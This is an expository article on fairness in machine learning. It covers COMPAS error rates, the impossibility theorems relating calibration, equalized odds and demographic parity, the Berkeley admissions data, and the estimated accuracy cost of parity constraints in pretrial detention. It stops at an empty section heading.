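# Accuracy and Fairness in Machine Learning: Impossibility Results and the Cost of Removing Mediated Disparity

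## Groups, predictions and the ways a disparity is measured

The field of fairness in machine learning studies how predictive models treat different groups of people. Banks use such models to estimate who will repay a loan, employers use them to rank applicants, and courts use them to estimate who will offend again. A model built to predict as accurately as possible will usually give one group higher predictions on average than another, because the groups differ in the information the model uses or in the outcome itself. Making these averages equal usually changes how accurate the predictions are. Researchers disagree about how large that change is and what follows from it, partly because "fair" has at least four common technical meanings in this field and "accurate" has three.

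### One table of right and wrong predictions

A predictor is a rule that takes the facts on file about a person, known as features, and returns a guess, Ŷ, about an outcome, Y. In the simplest case, both are either 1 ("positive") or 0. Positive means that the event happens, even if it is a bad one such as an arrest. Many predictors first compute a score, often an estimate of the probability that Y = 1, and predict 1 when the score passes a threshold. Disparity is measured between groups defined by a protected attribute, A, such as race or sex.

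The field's most discussed example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of offending again. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly in deciding whom to release before trial. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the county's scores from 2013 and 2014 and matched them with criminal records. The counts below come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which treats any score of 5 or more as a prediction of re-offending and a new arrest within two years as the outcome.

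| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, arrested again (true positives) | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, not arrested again (false positives) | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, arrested again (false negatives) | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, not arrested again (true negatives) | 990 | 1,139 |
| Total | 3,696 | 2,454 |

A group's base rate is the share of its members with a positive outcome. Here it is 51% for Black defendants (1,901 of 3,696) and 39% for white defendants (966 of 2,454).

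A loss function assigns each kind of mistake a number for how bad it is, and training a model means searching for a rule with a low average loss. If false positives and false negatives each count as 1, the average loss is the share of wrong predictions, which in the table is 36% for Black defendants and 33% for white defendants. The chapter *Classification*, from Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, gives the best possible rule for this case, which is to predict 1 whenever the probability of a positive outcome, given the features, exceeds one half. The threshold changes if one mistake is worse than the other. If wrongly flagging someone is four times as bad as wrongly clearing someone, the best rule flags only people whose probability exceeds four fifths.

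The unconstrained optimum is the predictor with the lowest expected loss when there is no fairness condition. Adding a condition restricts the choice of predictors, so the best one left cannot have a lower expected loss and will often have a higher one. The difference between the two expected losses is the excess loss of that condition. It cannot be negative if both predictors are evaluated with the same loss function on the same outcomes.

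### Four criteria

Demographic parity requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group. For a yes/no prediction and any two groups a and b, the condition is P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b). COMPAS violates it by 24 percentage points, since it put 59% of Black defendants and 35% of white defendants in the higher-risk category. The usual complaint about demographic parity is that it doesn't take the outcome Y into account. *Classification* gives the example of a company that hires from two groups at equal rates, but carefully from one and carelessly from the other. The company satisfies demographic parity, but the carelessly chosen employees then perform worse, which gives their group a bad track record.

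Equalized odds requires groups to have equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates, so it depends on the actual outcome as well as the prediction. Formally, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b) for both y = 0 and y = 1. Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had flagged 45% of the Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23% of the white ones (349 of 1,488). Among those the police arrested again, it had rated 28% of the Black defendants and 48% of the white ones low risk. A perfect predictor always satisfies equalized odds, but it violates demographic parity whenever base rates differ.

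Predictive parity conditions on the prediction instead of the outcome, and requires a positive prediction to be right equally often in every group: P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = b). COMPAS comes close to meeting this requirement. Police rearrested 63% of the Black defendants it flagged (1,369 of 2,174) and 59% of the white defendants it flagged (505 of 854).

Scores are calibrated within groups if, in each group, a share s of the people with score s have the positive outcome: P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s. The labels "low" and "higher" are not probabilities, but each can be assigned one from the data. Across all 7,214 defendants, including those of other races, 31% of those labeled low risk and 61% of those labeled higher risk had a new arrest. If 0.31 and 0.61 are used as the two scores, calibration within groups requires those same shares among both Black and white defendants.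 The actual shares are 35% and 63% for Black defendants and 29% and 59% for white defendants, so the scores are close to calibrated within groups, but not exactly.

Unlike the other criteria, calibration tends to result from ordinary training. The best possible score is the probability of the outcome given the features, and that score is calibrated within any group that the features identify. Predictive parity can still fail, because a "higher risk" label covers scores of both 0.55 and 0.95. If one group has more of its members near the top of that range, its positive predictions will be right more often.

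Differences in base rates cause much of the conflict between fairness measures. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a made-up example. Of 1,000 women on parole, 500 fail, and the predictor gets 40% of the failures and 40% of the successes wrong. Of 1,500 men, 1,000 fail, and the error rates are the same. Equalized odds therefore holds exactly. Yet a prediction of failure is right for 75% of the men who receive it and only 60% of the women, and a prediction of success is wrong for 57% of the men and 40% of the women. The incompatibility theorems of 2016 and 2017 established that this conflict is general.

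### The COMPAS dispute

The same conflict drove the public argument over COMPAS. In 2016 ProPublica reported, based on error rates, that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be labelled higher risk. Northpointe, the developer, analysed the same data and concluded the opposite. *Response to ProPublica*, published under the company's later name, equivant, "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias and appeals to predictive parity. On that measure, the table shows a small difference in the opposite direction: the higher-risk label was wrong for 41% of the white defendants who received it and 37% of the Black defendants.

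Each side was right about its own measure, but they had divided by different totals. A judge with a labelled defendant in court wants to know how often such labels turn out correct, and this hardly varied by race. But defendants who would not offend again care about their chance of being wrongly labelled, which varied greatly by race. ProPublica made this point in its reply, asking readers to look at the predictions from the position of the people the tool had wrongly classified.

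According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a mistake in the cutoff date left the dataset behind these counts with too many re-offenders relative to everyone else. Correcting it lowers the overall two-year re-offending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. False positive and false negative rates barely change, so the disparity that ProPublica reported remains. But the base rates and predictive values in the table, including the 63% and the 59%, are too high.

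### Where a disparity comes from

All four criteria compare frequencies, so they can show that two groups fare differently but not why. Deleting the protected attribute from the features does not help much, because other features usually carry the same information. For example, a browsing history contains thousands of facts that each correlate slightly with sex and together predict it fairly reliably.

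To separate the reasons, researchers draw a causal diagram, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the second. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, use one that they call the standard fairness model, which they had set out earlier in *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022). It has five elements:

- The protected attribute A, with an arrow straight to the outcome Y.
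- Mediators W, such as education, which the attribute affects and which in turn affect the outcome. Arrows run from A to W and from W to Y.
- Confounders Z, such as age or place of residence, which the attribute does not cause but which are associated with it. A two-headed arrow joins Z and A, and ordinary arrows run from Z to W and to Y.
- The outcome Y.
- The prediction Ŷ, which the model computes from A, Z and W.

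The group gap, which Plečko and Bareinboim call total variation, is the difference between two groups' average predictions. For a yes/no prediction, it is zero exactly when demographic parity holds. In the COMPAS table, it is 24 points (59% versus 35%). In the diagram, a gap can arise directly from the attribute, through the mediators, or through the confounders. In the Broward data, a defendant's prior convictions would belong among the mediators and age among the confounders. The formulas that divide a gap into these direct, mediated and spurious effects require further causal concepts, but the idea of a mediated disparity is older than the diagram, and its standard illustration does not involve an algorithm.

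In the fall of 1973 the University of California, Berkeley, received 12,763 applications to its graduate programmes. It admitted about 44% of the 8,442 men and 35% of the 4,321 women. Peter Bickel and two colleagues investigated whether the university had discriminated, and found that the difference largely vanished when they looked at each department separately. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* (Freedman, Pisani and Purves, 1998) gives the figures for the six largest departments, which received over a third of the applications.

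| Department | Share of men admitted | Share of women admitted | Men applying | Women applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| All six | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

Women were admitted at higher rates than men in four of the six departments and at slightly lower rates in the other two. Men's overall lead of 15 points comes from where people applied. Departments A and B admitted more than 60% of their applicants, and 51% of the men applied to them, compared with 7% of the women. Freedman and colleagues averaged the departmental rates using the same weights for both sexes, as if men and women had applied to each department in the same proportions. The men's rate was then 39% and the women's 43%, so the choice of department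 accounts for slightly more than all of the men's advantage in these six departments. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

In the diagram, sex is A, department is W and admission is Y. *Fair Enough?* (2023) treats the entire disparity as running through the mediator, department, with no direct discrimination by the committees. That reading assumes that no unrecorded trait influences both the choice of department and the chance of admission, which the table cannot show. The statistician William Kruskal objected to Bickel that there might be such a trait. Suppose that California residents favoured certain departments and were also admitted more easily. The women applying to a department might then have been residents more often than the men. If so, equal admission rates would conceal worse treatment of women. Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley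 Admissions data*, note that the later fairness papers they know of retell the Berkeley story without addressing this objection.

Even if the assumption holds, the admissions figures are not enough to determine whether the mediated part of the gap was acceptable. Bickel and his co-authors wrote that women were "shunted by their socialisation and education" toward crowded and poorly funded fields. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) draws on that remark to argue that one can still judge the overall result unfair because of what led women to choose those departments. An admissions office that accepts this argument has to decide whether to offset a disparity that its own committees did not create. If the office rejects the argument, it treats department choice as a permissible pathway, meaning a causal path whose contribution to the gap may remain.

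### Three things that "accuracy" can mean

When a paper reports that a fairness condition lowered accuracy, accuracy nearly always means the share of predictions that match the recorded labels. By that measure, COMPAS was correct for 64% of Black defendants and 67% of white defendants. The labels here are arrest records, which ProPublica linked to scores by name and date of birth. It found mismatches in nearly 4% of a sample of 400.

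A model can fit the recorded outcome without fitting the true one. A court presumably cares about offences, but police do not record every offence or arrest every offender. Imagine two groups of 100 people in which 50 people offend in each. The police arrest 40 of the offenders in one group and 20 in the other. A model that forecasts arrests perfectly is 100% accurate against the records and satisfies equalized odds, since it makes no recorded errors. Measured against actual offending, it is right for 90% of people in the heavily policed group and misses 20% of the offenders there. In the other group, it is right for 70% of people and misses 60% of the offenders. A fairness criterion that refers to Y inherits the errors in the recorded Y. *Classification* suggests that where people cannot agree on an adequate target, it may be right to stop using supervised learning for the task.

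Accuracy also does not measure how useful predictions are for making decisions. A rule that labeled every white defendant in the table low risk would have been right 61% of the time, only six points below COMPAS, but would not have helped a judge decide whom to release. Predictions can also change the outcomes they are about. If a school gives extra help to every student a model predicts is likely to drop out, and the help works, many of those students will stay and the model's recorded accuracy will fall. In the Berkeley data, the outcome was itself a decision. A model trained on those files could reproduce the committees' choices exactly, but that would not show whether the committees had picked the applicants most likely to finish their degrees.

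## Fairness criteria that cannot all hold at once

ProPublica and equivant judged COMPAS by different measures. Within a year of the dispute, researchers had proved that no tool can do well on both, except in a few special cases. One short proof covers scores, and another covers yes/no predictions.

### Scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, put three conditions on a score between 0 and 1. The score must be calibrated within groups. The average score of people with a positive outcome must be the same in every group (balance for the positive class), and so must the average score of people with a negative outcome (balance for the negative class). The two balance conditions are equivalent to equalized odds when the only scores are 0 and 1. When scores can also fall between 0 and 1, they are weaker than equalized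 odds, because only the averages have to match.

Take one group with base rate p. Under calibration, the scores of the people at any one score level add up to the number of positives among them. Summing over all levels, the group's total score equals its number of positives, so its average score is p. Now let u be the average score among the group's negatives and v the average among its positives. Negatives make up a share 1 − p of the group and positives a share p, so

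(1 − p)u + pv = p, which rearranges to u = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − v).

Balance requires both groups to have the same u and the same v. If v is below 1, p/(1 − p) must then be the same in both groups, so their base rates are equal. If v is 1, then u is 0, so every positive has a score of 1 and every negative a score of 0. The three conditions can therefore hold together only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

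Suppose the base rates are 0.5 and 0.2, and positives have an average score of 0.7 in both groups. Calibration then fixes the average score of negatives at 0.3 in the first group and 0.075 in the second. The COMPAS counts show the same pattern. Replacing each label with the share of people in that group with that label who were arrested again gives scores that are calibrated by construction. Defendants with no new arrest then have an average score of 0.48 if they are Black and 0.36 if white.

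The proof does not depend on how the scores were produced, so it also applies to a judge's private estimates of risk. Better data or a better algorithm can narrow the gap but cannot close it until prediction is perfect. The other exception, equal base rates, guarantees little by itself, since the score that always meets the three conditions in that case gives everyone the same number. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of the result, in which the data must approach one of the two exceptions as the permitted violations of the three conditions shrink towards zero. They do not recommend which condition to give up.

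### Yes/no predictions

In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) reached a similar result for predictions that are either positive or negative. It follows from an identity relating the base rate p, the false positive rate (FPR), the false negative rate (FNR) and the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of positive predictions that are correct.

The identity follows from counting. In a group of N people, pN are positive, and the predictor catches pN(1 − FNR) of them. These true positives are a share PPV of everyone flagged, so for each true positive there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives. Multiplying gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − p)N negatives gives

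FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

If two groups of 1,000 have base rates p of 0.5 and 0.2, and a predictor has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3 in both, its false positive rates must differ. In the first group, it correctly flags 350 of 500 positives and wrongly flags 233 of 500 negatives, a false positive rate of 0.47. In the second, it correctly flags 140 of 200 positives and wrongly flags 93 of 800 negatives, a rate of 0.12. The false positive rates differ by a factor of four because the odds, p/(1 − p), are 1 in the first group and 0.25 in the second. Lowering the first group's false positive rate to 0.12 while keeping its PPV at 0.6 would require raising its false negative rate to 0.825.

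When base rates differ, predictive parity and equalized odds conflict unless prediction is perfect or the predictor flags only people who are certain to be positive. Such certainty is possible in few real tasks, but where it is, PPV is 1 and the false positive rate is 0 in both groups, and the false negative rates can be equal at any level.

The identity also shows how much of the COMPAS disparity comes from base rates. The false positive rate was 1.91 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. That ratio is the product of three others: 1.63 from the odds of a new arrest, 0.85 from the slightly better precision of the higher-risk label for Black defendants, and 1.38 from the larger share of re-arrested Black defendants who were labeled higher-risk. Unequal base rates and predictive parity made some imbalance in error rates unavoidable, but not an imbalance of this particular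 size. Chouldechova found that large differences in error rates persisted at a different cutoff, when only scores of 8 or more counted as high risk.

The effect of an imbalance in error rates depends on what follows from the label. In Chouldechova's simplest case, a high-risk label brings a longer penalty. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between groups is then the extra penalty times the difference in false positive rates. If the label added 12 months, then at the COMPAS rates, Black defendants who would not reoffend would receive about 2.6 months more on average than their white counterparts. Some risk tools are instead used to direct help to people at high risk, and with those tools the group with the higher false positive rate would receive more help.

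Adjusting a predictor to fix one disparity tends to create another. Berk and colleagues show this by adjusting the men's predictor in their parole example, where error rates were equal for men and women but predictions of success were wrong more often for men. The adjusted predictor correctly predicts failure for 800 of the 1,000 men who fail, up from 600. Predictions of success are now wrong 40% of the time for both sexes, but the false negative rate is 20% for men and 40% for women.

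### Demographic parity

Demographic parity conflicts with calibration even more strongly. Calibration requires each group's average score to equal its base rate, while demographic parity requires the average scores to be equal across groups. If base rates differ, no score can satisfy both, even if it predicts perfectly.

When base rates differ between groups, a predictor can satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds only if it is no better than chance. The share of a group that receives a positive prediction is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is the group's base rate and TPR, the true positive rate, is 1 − FNR. If both error rates are equal across groups, the difference between the groups' shares is the difference in base rates times (TPR − FPR). With base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, a TPR of 0.7 and an FPR of 0.2, the predictor flags 45% of one group and 30% of the other. The shares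 can be equal only if TPR equals FPR, which means that positives are no more likely to be flagged than negatives. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) analyses how this conflict depends on the groups' base rates.

Predictive parity alone is easier to combine with demographic parity. If one group of 100 people has 50 positives and another group of 100 has 20, a predictor that flags ten people in each group, six of them correctly, satisfies both criteria. However, it misses 88% of the positives in the first group and 70% in the second.

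*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves all these conflicts for scores in general, including for a version of calibration that only requires a score to mean the same thing in both groups. It also proves that if the features have different distributions in two groups, then for any finite list of criteria that compare averages between the groups, the groups violate some criterion not on the list. The paper concludes that no finite checklist can certify fairness. This holds even when base rates are equal, but it depends on a broad definition of a fairness criterion. Any difference between the groups in the average of some function of the features counts as a violation, whether or not anyone would regard that difference as unfair.

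### The same conflict in test theory

Psychologists had debated many of the same questions forty years earlier. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the debate to the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, after which educational and employment tests came under scrutiny for racial bias. Anne Cleary proposed that a test is biased against a group if the regression line fitted to everyone consistently underpredicts outcomes for that group's members. Her criterion is close to calibration. Cleary compared admission test scores with college grades at three state-supported institutions and found little evidence of bias. Later, larger studies found that the test overpredicted Black students' grades.

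Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that a test could pass Cleary's criterion and still select too few members of the lower-scoring group. Thorndike's alternative was that the number of people selected, divided by the number who would succeed, should be the same in each group. That year Richard Darlington put both ideas into a common form, as conditions on the correlation between group membership and test score. Let g be the correlation between group and outcome, and r the correlation between test score and outcome. The correlation between group and score should then be:

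- g/r under Cleary's criterion
- g under Thorndike's
- g × r if group membership has no relation to the score once the outcome is known, which resembles equalized odds
- 0 under what is now called demographic parity.

With g = 0.2 and r = 0.5, the four answers are 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Darlington proved that Cleary's and Thorndike's criteria agree only if the test predicts perfectly (r = 1) or the outcome is unrelated to group (g = 0). Kleinberg and colleagues found the same two exceptions, although Hutchinson and Mitchell believe that Darlington's version of Cleary's criterion also needs the variables to be jointly normal.

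Other modern criteria soon followed. In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed equal true positive rates, and Robert Linn described predictive parity without advocating it. In 1976 Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick considered requiring both equal true positive rates and equal true negative rates, the criterion known as equalized odds. Research on such definitions then nearly stopped. Petersen and Novick had argued that selection should instead maximise expected utility, including a value placed on reducing disadvantage, and others concluded that statistics could not settle which criterion to use. In 2001 Cole called the results of the research "ultimately disappointing".

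### Keeping calibration and one error rate

The modern theorems rule out exact combinations, and several researchers have asked what remains possible if one condition is relaxed. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) keep calibration in *On Fairness and Calibration* but require only one kind of error to be equal across groups. They measure errors by average scores, as Kleinberg and colleagues do. The generalized false positive rate is u, the average score among negatives, and the generalized false negative rate is 1 − v. In a graph with these two rates as axes, the earlier equation places every calibrated score for a group on a straight line through the origin. The origin represents perfect prediction, and the far end of the line represents the score that gives everyone the group's base rate. Two groups with different base rates have different lines, which meet only at the origin.

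Equalizing one rate is possible if the better-predicted group can move far enough along its line, away from perfect prediction. Pleiss and colleagues do this by replacing the scores of randomly chosen members of that group with the group's base rate. Suppose u is 0.15 in a group with a base rate of 0.5, and 0.075 in a group with a base rate of 0.2. Giving everyone in the second group a score of 0.2 would raise its u to 0.2, so reaching 0.15 means replacing the scores of 60% of its members. This does not make predictions for the first group any more accurate. Pleiss and colleagues prove that no other calibrated solution has fewer errors, provided the original scores cannot be improved. Equalizing a different error measure as well again requires perfect prediction.

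Pleiss and colleagues tried the method on three datasets. When predicting whether someone earns over $50,000, they could equalize false negative rates between men and women, but the gap in false positive rates widened. For heart disease, the weighted error rates for middle-aged and older adults were already nearly equal, so little had to change. The method failed on COMPAS. In the two-label scores above, Black defendants with no new arrest average 0.48, but giving every white defendant the base rate would raise the average for their white counterparts only to 0.39. Equalizing the averages would require scores for white defendants that are worse than uninformative. Pleiss and colleagues suggest that collecting better data on the group that is predicted worse would be more useful.

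### Separating the score from the decision

Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, nevertheless report calibrated COMPAS scores with equal error rates. This is consistent with the impossibility result because they require calibration of the score but equal error rates only for the decisions made by comparing the score with a fixed cutoff. How far a score lies from the cutoff no longer affects the error rates.

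Suppose the base rates are again 0.5 and 0.2, and a classifier has a true positive rate of 0.7 and a false positive rate of 0.1 in both groups. In the first group, 87.5% of the people it flags and 25% of those it clears are positive. In the second, 64% of those it flags and 8% of those it clears are positive. If each person's score is the percentage of positives among people in their group who received the same decision, the scores are calibrated, and any cutoff between 0.25 and 0.64 reproduces the original decisions. This is consistent with both impossibility theorems because balance and predictive parity fail. The average score among negatives is 0.31 in the first group and 0.13 in the second, and the percentage of flagged people who are positive also differs between the groups.

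Reich and Vijaykumar prove that this works exactly when, in each group, the share of positives is at least the cutoff among those flagged and below the cutoff among those cleared. With these base rates and a cutoff of 0.5, the true positive rate must be at least four times the false positive rate. Whether a classifier can achieve that depends on how informative the features are.

With a cutoff of 0.54 for COMPAS, the method removed the racial differences in error rates while keeping the scores calibrated. A second test used survey data to predict whether people could pay their rent, mortgage and utilities, and simulated a lender that approves only applicants with a score above about 0.9. Before adjustment, 79.5% of creditworthy applicants with more education would have received a loan, compared with 66.1% of those with less. The method brought both figures to 72.7%. Requiring calibration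 in addition to equal true positive rates did not raise the lender's loss further.

This is an exception to the popular reading of the theorems, which is that calibration and equal error rates can never be reconciled. It is less clear that the method would work in court, because the designer has to know the cutoff, or at least a narrow range for it, in advance, and a judge who sees the score may apply a different one. The method also randomizes some scores, as the method of Pleiss and colleagues does.

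### Small tolerances

Most organisations would not demand exact equality. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022) derive a formula for how often false positive rates, false negative rates and overall accuracy can all be close to equal between groups with different base rates. If base rates differ by d and each measure may differ by up to γ, the share of all possible pairs of error rates that qualify is 4γ/d − 4γ²/d². For a base-rate gap of 20 percentage points and a tolerance of 5 points, this is 75%.

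That figure is less encouraging than it looks because it includes predictors that do worse than guessing and concerns equal accuracy, which never strictly conflicted with equalized odds. The two can hold exactly if the false positive rate equals the false negative rate. The combination that Chouldechova ruled out is equalized odds with predictive parity. Bell and colleagues found no formula for this combination and instead counted solutions on a grid of whole percentages. Across all pairs of base rates, the count rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 points. Solutions were most common when both base rates were near 50%. With a 5-point tolerance, they found feasible solutions for base-rate gaps of up to 10 points, and in some cases up to 20.

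Chouldechova's identity illustrates this for the COMPAS base rates of 51% and 39%. A predictor with PPVs of 70% and 65% and false negative rates of 45% and 40% would have false positive rates of about 25% and 21%. The groups differ by at most 5 points on each measure, though the predictor's PPVs are higher than those of COMPAS. If the base rates were 50% and 20%, the same PPVs and false negative rates would give false positive rates of 24% and 8%.

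Bell and colleagues also searched five real datasets, covering school tests, loans, diabetes and US census surveys. For each of 32 combinations of outcome and protected attribute, they looked for a group of people whose selection would keep all three measures within tolerance. They found one for at least some selection sizes in all but three combinations. One failure was a German test in Ukraine, where the base rates were 27% for rural pupils and 9% for urban pupils. The three measures were easier to satisfy together in a US dataset on travel times, even though the gap in base rates between racial groups was slightly larger, because the rates were closer to 50%.

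However, the search had access to the true outcomes and could select any individuals. It therefore showed that suitable selections exist, but a model working from the features may be unable to find them. Bell and colleagues leave that problem open.

### Which combinations remain

Defrance and De Bie (2023) catalogue which of seven fairness measures for yes/no predictions can be satisfied exactly at the same time. They call a combination possible if it leaves a range of values open for a range of unequal base rates. All 21 pairs are possible, but only 5 of the 35 triples are, and no set of four is. The five possible triples and the seven pairs not contained in any of them make up the twelve maximal sets, to which no further measure can be added.

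The triples offer less than their number suggests. Simple algebra shows what each one requires when base rates differ.

| Measures equal across groups | What holding all three requires |
|---|---|
| Share flagged, false negative rate, false positive rate | Predictions unrelated to the outcome |
| False negative rate, false positive rate, accuracy | The two error rates equal each other |
| Share of positive predictions that are right, share of negative predictions that are right, accuracy | The two shares equal each other |
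| False negative rate, share of positive predictions that are right, ratio of false negatives to false positives | Nothing more than the first two |
| False positive rate, share of negative predictions that are right, ratio of false negatives to false positives | Nothing more than the first two |

The top row combines demographic parity with equalized odds, which only an uninformative predictor can satisfy together. It counts as "possible" because the definition does not require the predictor to be useful. In the last two rows, the third measure follows from the other two. Only the two remaining triples add a real constraint and still allow a useful predictor, and neither combines equalized odds with predictive parity.

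### Conflict between criteria and loss of accuracy

None of these theorems gives the excess loss from imposing a single criterion. They depend on base rates, but the loss also depends on how well the features predict the outcome. For example, suppose two groups of equal size have base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, and each wrong prediction counts as a loss of 1. If the features predict the outcome perfectly, the unconstrained optimum makes no mistakes and satisfies equalized odds with no excess loss. It flags 50% of one group and 20% of the other, so demographic parity would require getting at least 15% of all predictions wrong. If the features carry no information beyond group membership, flagging nobody is an optimal rule, and it is wrong about 35% of people. This rule already satisfies demographic parity, so imposing that criterion adds no loss. The base rates and the conflict between demographic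 parity and calibration are the same in both cases.

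## The view that parity is paid for in accuracy

Imposing a single fairness criterion can reduce accuracy even when it conflicts with no other criterion. Many researchers treat this loss as unavoidable. Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet (2020), in *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning*, write that "to become fair, an algorithm must sacrifice prediction accuracy". The claim rests on a short optimization argument, and several theorems quantify the loss.

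### The constrained optimum

A fairness condition narrows the choice of predictors, so its excess loss cannot be negative. If the condition rules out every predictor that attained the lowest loss, it is binding and the excess loss is positive. Making the condition stricter rules out more predictors, so it cannot reduce the excess loss. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) calls the excess loss the price of fairness.

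Nothing in the argument depends on fairness. A rule that no prediction may end in a 7 would also lower accuracy or leave it unchanged. The argument gives the direction of the effect but not its size, and for a real model even the direction depends on three assumptions:

- The labels are correct. If the records are biased against one group, a fairness condition may move a model closer to the true outcomes.
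- The model serves the same population that supplied its training data. Asiaee and Aryan give the example of a health model trained at academic medical centres, where a minority makes up 10% of patients, and then used in a region where it makes up 30%.
- The model without the condition is already at the optimum. If it is not, a fairness condition may improve it by luck.

Asiaee and Aryan split the observed difference in error between a fair model and an ordinary one into three parts. The first is how far the fair model falls short of the best fair model, and the second is the price of fairness. The third, which is subtracted from the other two, is how far the ordinary model falls short of the unconstrained optimum. If these are 1, 2 and 4 percentage points, the fair model's error rate is 1 point lower than the ordinary model's (1 + 2 − 4 = −1), even though the price of fairness is 2 points.

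Their remedy is to reweight the training data towards the population the model will be used on before making the comparison. With small samples, they recommend reweighting only partway, because heavy weights on a few people make the model unstable. Apparent gains from fairness in such comparisons therefore show that the ordinary model was a poor approximation of the optimal one, and do not refute the argument.

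### One threshold or several

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, applied the argument to pretrial detention. Let Y be 1 if a defendant would commit a violent crime when released, and let p(x) be the probability of this for a defendant with features x. A decision rule d(x) gives the probability of detaining that defendant. Detaining one person has a cost c, between 0 and 1, measured in violent crimes prevented. The immediate utility of the rule is

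u(d) = E[Y × d(X)] − c × E[d(X)] = E[d(X) × (p(X) − c)].

The second form follows because p(x) is the average of Y among people with features x. The word "immediate" means that the formula leaves out long-term effects.

Without a fairness condition, the best rule detains everyone whose risk p(x) is at least c and releases everyone else, because this maximizes each defendant's contribution, d(x) × (p(x) − c). The cost c is the same for all defendants, so the threshold is too.

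Demographic parity requires the rule to detain the same share r of each group. For any given r, the total cost of detention is fixed, and the rule prevents the most crime by detaining the riskiest share r of each group. Each group's threshold is the risk level that separates this share from the rest. If the groups have different distributions of risk, their thresholds will generally differ.

The proof for equal false positive rates uses an exchange. Suppose that within one group a rule detains some people with a risk of 0.2 while releasing others with a risk of 0.6. Releasing ten of the lower-risk people frees eight who would not have offended. Detaining twenty of the higher-risk people locks up eight who would not have offended, so the false positive rate stays the same. The exchange prevents twelve violent crimes instead of two and detains ten more people, which raises utility by 10 − 10c,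 a gain because c is below 1. Any rule that is not a threshold within each group allows such an exchange, so the best rule must be a threshold in each group. The thresholds that equalize false positive rates again generally differ between groups.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues assume that risk varies continuously, with no cluster of people at exactly the same value. If there are clusters, a rule may have to randomize among people at the threshold.

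Supporters of this view object that separate thresholds hold people to different standards, as well as reducing utility. Separate thresholds could mean detaining a white defendant with a 15% risk and releasing a Black defendant with the same risk. A single threshold holds everyone to the same standard, which Corbett-Davies and colleagues call "one important understanding of equality".

Parity can conflict with accuracy even when groups have equal base rates. Suppose that everyone in one group has a risk of 20%, while in another group half the people have a risk of 5% and half have a risk of 35%. Both groups average 20%, but a threshold of 30% detains nobody in the first group and half of the second.

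### The estimated cost in Broward County

Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated the loss for 3,377 Black and white defendants in ProPublica's data. The outcome was an arrest for a violent crime within two years. They trained their own risk model on all the available features except race, rather than using the COMPAS scores. Their model ranked a randomly chosen re-offender above a randomly chosen non-offender 75% of the time, compared with 73% for COMPAS. Adding race did not improve their model's performance.

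Every rule in the test detained 30% of defendants, roughly the share that COMPAS rated medium or high risk for violence. The researchers chose the thresholds using 70% of the data, measured the results on the other 30%, and averaged over 100 random splits. The table compares each fair rule with the single threshold. A "low-risk" detainee is someone the single threshold would have released.

| Condition | Detainees who are low-risk | Estimated rise in violent crime by released defendants |
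|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Parity among defendants with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

Out of every 1,000 people, demographic parity would mean detaining about 51 low-risk defendants in place of 51 higher-risk ones. The single threshold also has a drawback, because 40% of Black defendants were detained under it, compared with 18% of white defendants. Among defendants with no new violent arrest, the rates were 32% and 14%.

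The last row of the table uses conditional statistical parity, which requires equal detention rates only among people who are alike on certain "legitimate" factors. Corbett-Davies and colleagues counted only the number of prior convictions as legitimate and sorted defendants into four bands: none, one or two, three or four, and five or more. Prior convictions are a mediator in the causal diagram, and when the rule may let them influence detention, the estimated increase in violent crime falls from 9% to 4%. If every feature counted as legitimate, the condition would not restrict the rule, so there would be no increase. At Berkeley, the same condition with department as the legitimate factor would have required equal admission rates within each department. Most of the large departments were already close to that.

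How much is lost by requiring parity in Broward therefore depends heavily on which mediators are judged acceptable, and neither the theorem nor the data can settle that question. The percentages have other limits. They are relative increases, so they do not show how many additional crimes there would be, and they count arrests as crimes. They apply to a detention rate of 30%, and the table of results gives no margins of error.

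### A floor under the error rates

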